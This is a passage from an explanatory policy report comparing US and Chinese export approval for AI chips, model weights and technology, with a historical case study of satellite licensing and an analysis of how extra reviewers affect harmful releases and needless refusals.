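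State's objections seem to have delayed the licences by a few months and may have tightened the terms, but they did not prevent approval. An appeal was unlikely to achieve more, because the final decision rests with the President, who had announced his decision before the departments began their review.

### Remote access: November 2026

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which could receive American chips without a licence. In those cases no application reached BIS, so State and Defense had nothing to review.

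This gap led to a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips for its data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on a control list. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Megaspeed says it follows the rules and there is no evidence it shipped chips to China illegally.

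Former Commerce officials told CBS News that additions to the Entity List had come to "a complete stop". The last additions were in October 2025, and no gap had lasted a full year since 2008, according to the CBS report *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Trump suggested that the delay over Megaspeed might be because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to avoid worsening relations with China.

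BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or other listed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also impose the requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter.

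Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, with exceptions for some American-linked or preapproved buyers. The same rule formally removed an unenforced Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule is in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, but BIS described it in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Executive Order 12981 does not name Treasury as a reviewing department. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from its own rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

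### Bypassing the formal reviewer

The bypass was probably lawful in form, because BIS still issued the rule and the President supervises every department involved. There is more doubt about the rule's content. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points, and a company challenging the rule could use them.

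There is a reasonable case for what Treasury and the White House did. The appeals process covers only licence applications, so a department that thinks the controls are too weak cannot use it to force a new rule. Four agencies wanted action on Megaspeed, and by Bessent's account Commerce could wait. If the lead agency will not act and the others have no formal way to make it, only the White House can resolve the dispute.

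The drawback is that BIS must now interpret, license and enforce a rule that it has publicly attributed to others. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence if they want to continue, which gives them until 17 February 2027. An operator that applied in the first week would have its answer in time if BIS worked at its average speed, but not at the speeds that most companies in the CSIS survey reported. If BIS is slow or unwilling to grant licences, the requirement could become a ban in practice.

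In both chip cases, the decision came from above the departments. With the H200, the President promised sales before the review began. On remote access, the White House and Treasury tightened controls that Commerce had left alone. Trump did not endorse either side in the cabinet, and told reporters that he "can't say either is wrong or right" (Horsley, 2026, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*). The formal procedure has most influence over cases that no president or cabinet secretary cares about, which include nearly all of the 30,500 applications in 2025. On the few that matter most to national security, a reviewing department's influence depends more on its access to the White House than on its vote.

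Congress may learn more about how these decisions were made. Democratic lawmakers have told Lutnick to preserve records of Nvidia's export licences, and he has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to the Financial Express article *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

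## How does China review exports of AI technology?

China lets companies export most technology freely, bans the export of some, and requires a licence for the rest. Commerce and science officials decide on licences together, and a company needs permission both before it negotiates with a foreign buyer and after it signs a contract. The government used a different law to block Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus in April 2026.

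### The catalogue

The basic rules are in *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2020), the regulation on technology imports and exports issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It defines an export as any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including by licensing a patent, selling a trade secret or providing a technical service.

The Ministry of Commerce and other departments draw up a catalogue of banned and restricted technologies. Companies may not export the banned ones and need a licence for the restricted ones. For everything else they only have to register the contract, which is valid even without registration. Nuclear, military and dual-use technologies have their own rules.

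Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* dates the first catalogue to 2001 and lists revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The latest revision, in July 2025, mainly concerned battery materials and lithium processing and did not change the AI entries.

### Permission before negotiating and after signing

China's Ministry of Commerce's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), a set of rules issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology, explains how a company gets a licence for a restricted technology:

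1. The company applies to the commerce department of its province. If the technology is a state secret, it must pass a secrecy review first.
2. The commerce department sends the file to the provincial science department within five working days. The science department has 15 working days to organise an expert review and report back.
3. The commerce department reviews the trade side. The decision is due within 30 working days of the application.
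4. If the answer is yes, the company receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Until then it may not hold substantive negotiations or make any binding promise to a buyer.
5. After signing, the company submits the contract and a list of the technical data it will send. The commerce department checks that the contract is genuine and decides on the licence within 15 working days.
6. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence. If its main terms change later, the company must apply again.

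The official time limits add up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, plus however long the negotiations take.

The ban on early negotiation, like the Pentagon's rule against creating a "false impression", stops a company from presenting officials with a deal it has already made. The disadvantage is that officials judge the risk before there is a contract to read, and in the second stage they check only whether the contract is genuine. The published criteria do not mention the buyer's identity or its planned use of the technology, although reviewers could consider both under national security.

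### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 the Trump administration ordered ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August China added AI technologies to the catalogue, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. One new restricted entry covered technology that uses data analysis to push personalised content to users, such as TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance would now need China's permission to sell the algorithm, the most valuable part of the business.

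The commerce ministry describes changes to the catalogue as routine, but the timing of this one suggests it was not. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links it to the American threat to ban the app.

The dispute lasted more than five years. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. In September 2025 Chinese officials said that a framework deal with Washington included licensing the algorithm, and that China would review the export under its own law. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, reports that the dispute ended in a joint venture, announced in January 2026, in which American investors hold a majority and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent.

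It is unclear whether the commerce ministry put the algorithm through its two-stage procedure. The listing did not prevent the change of ownership, but it probably helped China insist that the algorithm be licensed and not sold, since no buyer could lawfully obtain it from China without the government's agreement.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or data analysis. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The press estimated the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

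China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with Chinese law, including the rules on technology exports (Liao, 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*). On 27 April the government prohibited the deal, which had already closed, and ordered the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Associated Press, 2026) described the announcement as a one-line statement, and the decision gave no reasons.

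The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for national security. This office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, which leads the review with the commerce ministry. According to *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, this was the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

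Some observers doubted that the order would have much practical effect. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the decision, who told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it would operate independently again and delete some data created since the sale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta had already built some of the technology into its own products, and it is much harder to take back what its engineers learned.

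Lawyers disagree about how much the technology export rules mattered. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the deal appears to have raised serious concerns under them, because Manus's engineers developed its algorithms largely in China. The Chambers analysis is more cautious, noting that the catalogue's controls on speech technology and AI interfaces cover only those designed for Chinese and China's minority languages, and that the authorities never publicly found that the export rules applied. This view fits the text of the rules better. It may also explain why the authorities used an investment review, which can stop any deal that affects national security, whether or not the technology is on a list.

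If Manus's technology left China, it probably left when the company moved to Singapore, months before Meta bought it. The authorities have not said whether that move was an unlicensed export. The export regulation already covered technology transferred through investment. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, reinforce this for companies that invest abroad, for instance by contributing technology in exchange for shares in a foreign company. The rules also created a national security review for outbound investment in sensitive technologies, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

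### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and asked for comments by 15 November. The AI proposals consist of six bans and 17 restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposed bans include those on software that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and on AI agents for defence or core government systems.

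The most far-reaching restriction covers the core technology of large models, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would need a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for those learned numbers)
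- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The third condition is awkward for exporters because a model could enter or leave the top ten between application and delivery.

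Separate entries in the proposal would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", which could harm national security or the economy if leaked. A model would be exempt from the restriction if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and it meets other safety conditions.

The treatment of a large model would then depend on how it reaches foreign users:

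| Route | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app or online service | No licence |
| Foreign customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| The developer has already published the weights | No licence |
| The developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | Counts as an export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The developer installs it on another company's servers abroad | Licence |
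| The developer licenses unpublished weights to a foreign company | Licence |

Online access is free of controls because the weights stay in China. The exemption for published weights is harder to explain on security grounds, since publishing them gives them to everyone, but it protects a business model that many Chinese AI companies rely on. The proposal is less clear about the first release of a large model's weights. It would offer automatic licences for open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might still have to apply before publishing, even if approval were certain.

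### Weights and researchers in 2026

The October announcement immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This rule applies until the revised catalogue is in force. It covers licensing model weights to a foreign company and passing control of a technology to a foreign owner, as in the Manus deal. Registration notifies the ministry of a transfer, but companies do not need its approval. By late November the ministries had not adopted the proposal. Neither the proposal nor the registration rule bans companies from publishing model weights.

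International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* repeated a report that American investors now need government approval to put money into Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying that the government had "never required" technology firms to refuse foreign investment. The two claims are compatible, because a government can require approval for an investment without telling companies to refuse it.

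Accounts differ on whether China barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had. The Wall Street Journal described the measure as guidance and not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

The government later created a formal power to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country, under State Council rules that took effect on 15 September. According to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a Japanese export control centre's translation and commentary, the commerce ministry and other departments can use this power against people who have broken export control or technology trade rules and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Officials must normally give the person written reasons, but can withhold them where national security is at stake. The same article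 limits other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. The article does not mention AI and applies to people who have broken a rule, so it is not a general ban on travel by AI researchers.

### How the two reviews compare

China has no single approval process for AI technology. The licence and the investment review differ on most of the five features used earlier:

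| | Technology export licence | Foreign investment security review |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The exporter | The parties to the investment |
| Who reviews | Provincial commerce and science departments | An office led by the NDRC and the commerce ministry |
| Risk standard | No danger to national security, and a good fit with trade, industrial and science policy | Effect on national security |
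| Time limits | 30 working days, then 15 after signing | 15, 30 and 60 working days, which officials can extend |
| Who settles disagreement | Not stated | Not stated |

China's procedure, unlike the American one, does not favour the exporter when officials miss a deadline. The company still has no licence, and exporting without one can lead to prosecution or a fine of up to five times the illegal gains. The Chinese rules do not specify what happens if the science department is late with its review.

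China's rules do not specify whether the commerce department can approve an export that the science department opposes. The regulation requires the two departments to review applications together, which could mean anything from consulting each other to both having to agree. Within a province, the provincial government would presumably settle a serious dispute.

The science department is a weaker check on AI exports than the State Department is on American nuclear exports. It must consider national security, but also whether the export will help sell Chinese equipment and high-tech products. The commerce and science departments therefore both have a reason to approve. The procedure gives no role to the defence or foreign ministries. Provincial officials may also want a local company to succeed abroad, though the national commerce and science ministries supervise their work.

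A company can challenge an unfavorable licensing decision through an administrative appeal or in court. A security review decision is final, so Meta and Manus had neither option. Chambers suggests that officials would normally have discussed the case with the companies before issuing a ban, but the published decision does not show whether they did.

Provincial departments must report the licences they approve to the commerce ministry by 31 January each year. The rules do not require anyone to publish those reports or to count refusals, so China has no equivalent of the American figures on approval rates and waiting times.

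## Do approval requirements stop harmful transfers, and what do they cost?

An approval requirement leaves little evidence when it works. If officials stop a company from sending rocket data abroad, nobody finds out whether the buyer would have misused it. Governments keep many refusals secret, and companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, so researchers may find few refusals to count even under a very strict rule.

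As of 1998, the US government had never denied a licence application for a satellite launch, according to GAO's testimony to the Senate (Schinasi 1998, *Export Controls*). Reviewers may have been lax, exporters may have asked only for what they would get, or officials may have dealt with the risks by attaching conditions.

Failures are also hard to detect. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that Pentagon officials did not know whether controlled technology had changed hands at launches and meetings they had not attended. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the government was extremely unlikely to learn of such a transfer unless it happened to find evidence elsewhere. The absence of known leaks may therefore reflect either effective controls or poor monitoring.

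### What a second reviewer adds

As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed transfers would do harm. Each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful transfers released | Harmless transfers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 95 |
| Two independent reviewers, who must both agree | 2 | about 180 |
| The same, but the second copies the first in half the cases | 6 | about 138 |
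| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can approve | 18 | about 10 |

The second reviewer sees only the transfers the first one approved, of which 10 are harmful and 855 are harmless. If it works independently, it blocks eight of the harmful transfers and about 85 of the harmless ones. If it copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, it blocks only four of the harmful transfers, because it approves five by copying and misses one of the other five.

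A second reviewer that copied every decision of the first would only add delay. It adds protection only to the extent that its judgement is independent, and that protection always comes with more refusals.

Each extra reviewer also blocks more harmless transfers for every harmful one stopped. The first blocks about two, and the second blocks about 11 because the first has already stopped most of the harmful transfers. A third would block about 48. A government might well accept 11 needless refusals to keep one warhead design secret, but probably not to withhold one paper on tides.

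These ratios depend on how common harmful proposals are. If only five in 1,000 proposals were harmful, the second reviewer would block more than 100 harmless transfers for each harmful one it stopped. The real share is unknown and surely differs between nuclear weapon data and commercial exports. Real reviewers can also attach conditions, which may remove the risk without blocking the transfer.

### Vetoes and duplication in political science

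*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995), the standard account of how vetoes affect decisions, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Tsebelis was writing about parties, presidents and legislatures, but the idea applies fairly easily to agencies.

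When agencies disagree, a veto keeps the default in place. Nuclear weapon data are secret by default, so each agency with a veto makes a release less likely. Most commercial trade is legal by default, so a veto over new controls helps exports continue. This is why other departments struggled to tighten the rules on Megaspeed while Commerce was unwilling to act. Giving a veto to an agency that shares the proposing party's aims has little effect in either case, because the agency will rarely use it.

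Martin Landau, another American political scientist, defended duplication in government when reformers mostly saw it as waste. His 1969 article, quoted at length in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's demonstration that adding spare parts can make a reliable system out of unreliable ones. The chance of failure falls exponentially with each spare, so a few can make a system much more reliable. In the example above, harmful releases fall from 10 to 2 with a second reviewer, and to fewer than one with a third. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm later called efficiency the most "pernicious" doctrine ever imposed on public administration.

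Landau's argument for duplication needs qualifying when applied to approvals, because duplication guards against only one kind of error at a time. Requiring two agencies to agree protects against a bad release, while letting either agency approve alone protects against a wrong refusal but lets more harmful transfers through, as the last row of the table shows.

The argument also assumes that the parts fail separately, which people often do not. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen:

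- Common-mode error: one fault, such as a disloyal guard, defeats several protections at once.
- Social shirking: people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take more risks.

Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) agreed that guards are not like spare machine parts, because they affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem would arise in deciding how many people to assign to any safety or security task, which would include reviewing exports. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made matters worse. A simulation cannot show how often this happens in real organisations.

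Shirking could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each became less careful and caught only 55 per cent of harmful transfers, together they would release about 10 of the 50, as many as one careful reviewer would.

### Who licensed American satellites

Communications satellites are the best real-world test of approval requirements, because licensing authority over them moved between departments several times. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built satellites. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger two years earlier had left American companies short of launch capacity.

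A satellite maker and the launch company have to discuss how to attach the satellite and what stresses it will face, and these discussions can help a missile programme. *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology last updated in 2003, describes a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology in space rockets and ballistic missiles. Six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

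| Period | Who licensed commercial communications satellites |
|---|---|
| Until 1992 | State |
| 1992–1996 | Commerce, except for satellites with any of nine militarily sensitive features, which stayed with State |
| 1996–1999 | Commerce |
| 1999–2014 | State |
| From 2014 | Commerce for most, State for those with military functions |

The 1996 move shows how one department can get around another's refusal. In October 1995 the Secretary of State, on the advice of an interagency technical group, refused to give up control of the sensitive satellites. Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the President, and in March 1996 President Clinton gave Commerce control of all of them.

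The choice of department directly affected which exports were approved. When the United States imposed sanctions on China in 1993 over missile exports, it stopped approving satellites on the State Department's list but kept permitting those on the Commerce Department's.

Having more agencies review a transfer did not make the review stricter. According to Schinasi, Commerce's process involved five agencies, while State's commonly involved only State and Defense. State routinely deferred to Defense on national security, which in effect gave Defense a veto. Under Commerce, Defense had to win over a majority of the agencies or appeal to cabinet level, and nobody had made such an appeal in recent years. The 1999 return to State's process reduced the number of reviewers but gave more power to Defense, the agency with the most interest in security.

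### Eight licences without safeguards

GAO's 1999 audit comes closest to measuring how well the reviewers did. The auditors examined all 43 licensed campaigns to launch American commercial communications satellites on Chinese, Russian or Ukrainian rockets from 1989 to February 1999, looking for five conditions that protected technology.

All 43 campaigns had limits on technical data and on physical access to the satellite. The 11 that State licensed also had three other conditions: Pentagon monitors, a written plan for controlling technology, and an explicit duty to follow the safeguards agreement with the launching country. Eight of the 32 that Commerce licensed lacked those three conditions, and seven of the eight were for launches in China.

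State and Defense reviewed the eight licences and did not object. Their officials said they had assumed State would add the missing conditions when it licensed the technical data, but the exporters believed the Commerce licence was enough and never applied to State. In five other campaigns, the exporters did apply, and State added the conditions. Commerce officials said they were often unaware of State's licences, so it was partly luck that those five campaigns had the conditions.

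Three departments had reviewed each of the eight licences, and all three missed the same gap. This is a real case of what Sagan calls shirking, and it shows how reviewers can make the same mistake independently. Each department had a sensible reason to think the problem lay elsewhere. Commerce thought making exporters pay for monitors would amount to a fee it had no power to charge, and Defense had no separate budget for the monitors.

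The State Department's licensing office always required monitors, but a different State office reviewed Commerce's applications and did not ask for them. A department's approval may therefore reflect the judgement of one small office that does not know what the rest of the department does.

Defending its record in SpaceNews, Commerce argued that State, Defense and the arms control agency had unanimously supported every satellite licence it had approved since the 1996 transfer. Disagreements reached assistant secretaries in perhaps 5 per cent of its cases. Unanimity is weak evidence of careful review, because inattentive reviewers can also agree. State and Defense had not objected to the eight flawed licences either.

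All eight dated from 1994 to early 1996, when the two departments shared the work. From 1997, when Commerce alone licensed satellites and was under pressure from the other two departments, every licence had all five conditions. Congress moved licensing back to State partly because it feared that the 1996 transfer had weakened the controls. GAO's dates suggest that confusion over shared authority did more harm than the transfer.

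### Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin

The auditors found possible violations or monitoring problems in 14 of the campaigns, and three in which sensitive technology had definitely gone abroad.

In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. Hughes investigated for the insurers and wrote a report. A single Commerce licensing officer decided that the report contained nothing beyond what the original licence covered, and Hughes gave it to the Chinese launch company. Commerce did not consult State or Defense, and Defense did not receive the documents until July 1998. Defense then concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to correct serious flaws in how they calculated the stresses on a rocket and its nose cone.

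In February 1996 another Chinese rocket exploded, destroying a satellite built by Loral. The insurers wanted outside confirmation of the cause, so Loral led a review committee that included Hughes. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing without a licence or government monitor. Loral admitted that the committee gave its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department, but said Chinese investigators had already found the fault, a defective solder joint. American officials worried less about the joint than about Chinese engineers learning Western methods of diagnosing failures.

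The third case concerned a small Chinese motor that pushes a satellite into its final orbit. Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, wrote a 50-page assessment of the motor and sent it to the Pentagon for review. Reviewers blacked out all but five pages. According to the State Department's charges, Martin Marietta had already sent ten unedited copies to its customer, a Hong Kong company partly owned by the Chinese state.

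The companies settled with the State Department without criminal prosecution. Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $13 million in 2000 and Loral $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. The companies spent part of each sum on improving their own compliance.

None of the three transfers passed a full interagency review. In the Hughes case the reviewing agencies never saw the proposal, Loral did not seek approval, and in the third case the review worked but the company had bypassed it. The error model leaves out such failures because it counts only proposals that reach a reviewer. A second or third reviewer would not have helped unless someone had also made sure they were consulted.

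The known transfers are too few to show how much the licence conditions helped. One came from the eight campaigns without full conditions and two from the other 35. The rate is higher for the eight, but one more discovery in either group would change the comparison considerably. Officials were also least likely to notice a transfer at the unmonitored launches.

### The Cox report and the harm to security

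In June 1998 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 to create a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats to investigate technology transfers to China. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired it. The committee approved its report unanimously that December and published a declassified version in May 1999.

The House Select Committee's report concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the necessary licences, making its rockets more reliable. Its chapter on Hughes, *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, found that the lessons China learned applied directly to the nose cones of rockets that launched Chinese military satellites. Hughes claimed that officials had cleared what it told China after an earlier launch failure in 1992, but neither the company nor the agencies had kept records that fully supported this.

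The Chinese government denied having gained anything and said its nose cone was a proven design. The companies denied breaking the law, although Hughes later acknowledged that the offences were serious.

The transfers did some damage, but probably not much. In a separate report, the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had built American technology into the long-range missiles it had already deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, said the transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". After a run of failures, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. This record fits the committees' view, but Chinese engineers would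 also have learned from the failures without American help.

Experts could not agree on how much harm the best-known leaks had done, even with several official investigations and access to secret documents. The harm from ordinary approvals, which nobody investigates, is unlikely to be measured exactly.

One of the Cox committee's 38 recommendations would have required the reviewing agencies to reach consensus on export licences, giving each of them a veto. The White House replied that this would "hinder the deliberative process", and also opposed longer reviews in which mid-level officials could cause "indefinite" delays. Appeals over commercial licences are still decided by majority vote.

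Congress had already returned control of satellite exports to the State Department, effective March 1999. It is hard to judge from this change how well State's review would have caught harmful transfers to China, because State soon had almost nothing to review. Missile sanctions blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001, and by late 2003 China had not launched a commercial satellite since 2000.

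### What the return to State cost

The main evidence on costs comes from two government studies. One, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), found that American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. It estimated that the State Department's licensing process cost these companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

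The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) was much larger. The bureau used its legal power to make organisations answer, and by April 2013 it had 3,780 responses from companies, universities and government agencies. Of these, 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012. It reported that:

- 35 per cent of the 995 said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of the controls. Their estimates added up to between $988 million and $2 billion over four years.
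- 336 respondents had avoided exporting products that State controlled, and 201 had avoided exporting those that Commerce controlled.
- 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.
- 28 per cent of universities that used the system had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9 per cent of companies.
- 19 had moved production or research abroad.

Most companies that reported lost sales put them below $2 million, but two each reported more than $100 million, at least a fifth of the lower total. Small suppliers may have been hurt more than their dollar losses suggest. AMSAT's *Report released on harmful ITAR effects to US space industry* repeats an industry association's summary of a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that second- and third-tier suppliers were hit especially hard because they need export sales to pay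 for research. That study used a government survey of more than 200 companies, probably the one behind the 2007 assessment, so it adds little independent evidence.

Companies were estimating sales that never happened, and they had an interest in looser rules. Commerce also had an interest, since its 2014 report supported a reform that would give it more authority. The survey also covered State's and Commerce's rules together, and some respondents could not tell them apart. Of the 201 who said they had avoided products under Commerce's controls, 27 gave explanations that mentioned State's rules.

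### Other reasons for the decline

Other changes between the late 1990s and 2005 could also have caused the fall in market share from 63 to 41 per cent. Telecommunications companies cut their investment sharply after 2000, which alone would have lowered the American share if American operators were more likely than others to buy American satellites. The missile sanctions closed the Chinese market from September 2001, although that may partly be a result of the return to State, since Commerce had kept permitting satellites under the 1993 sanctions. Companies also sell only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of orders can change market shares considerably.

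In 2011 the bureau reviewed 27 earlier studies of the space industry and found complaints not only about export rules but also about uncertain government budgets, stronger foreign competition, irregular orders for small suppliers and a shortage of skilled workers. The export rules themselves encouraged foreign competition, so these two complaints partly overlap. European companies began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts covered by State's arms export rules. Respondents said that some foreign customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier, and that others were surprised to learn that a licence might add six months to their wait.

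The controls probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but the studies do not establish how much. The detailed accounts of lost customers are more convincing evidence than the totals, and the timing of the decline is also consistent with this explanation. The $588 million a year is best read as what companies believed they had lost.

In some cases, approval requirements also reduced security. One company told the bureau that a foreign competitor had designed a satellite without controlled American parts so that customers could launch it on China's Long March rocket. China kept the launch business, and the American government could not set licence conditions or send monitors. Refusing approval protects a technology only if the buyer cannot get something similar elsewhere.

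### The 2014 split

In 2013, Congress again let the President move satellites between State and Commerce control. The new rules, reported in SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (May 2014), gave Commerce most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts. State kept those with military or intelligence functions and 16 critical technologies. Because some products moved while others, often from the same company, stayed, researchers can compare the two groups over the same years, which the 1999 change did not allow.

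The reform also varied the review by destination. Under the plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's report, companies could send many items to NATO members and close allies without a licence, while applications for China would face a policy of denial. Thirteen of the industry's top 20 foreign markets were eligible for the exemption.

In the invented example, this kind of sorting helps more than adding reviewers. If officials could exempt 500 harmless proposals in advance, two independent reviewers would still release only two harmful transfers, but they would wrongly block about 86 harmless ones instead of 180. However, nobody would check the exempt proposals case by case, so if 10 of the 50 harmful proposals were among them, all 10 would go abroad.

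## What happened when the United States required an export licence for AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Other departments had no formal part in the decision to impose the requirement. A lawsuit that might have tested whether it was lawful ended without a ruling.

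### The 2025 control on model weights

The US government had tried to control AI models once before. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

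Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes how the control, numbered 4E091, worked. It covered a model if training had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same figure that Chinese ministries proposed for their own catalogue in 2026. Exporters needed a licence for every country, and BIS would normally refuse one for most of them. The rule exempted:

- published weights
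- closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher
- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, measured by training operations.

Under the last exemption, the threshold would rise whenever someone published a larger model. This made sense, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anybody can download. It also meant that a Chinese company could loosen American controls by publishing the weights of a larger model.

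BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold, so the control was a preparation for later ones. It covered only copies of a model's weights, so a company needed no licence to let customers abroad use its chatbot.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO later accepted that Commerce had not yet repealed anything, but found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

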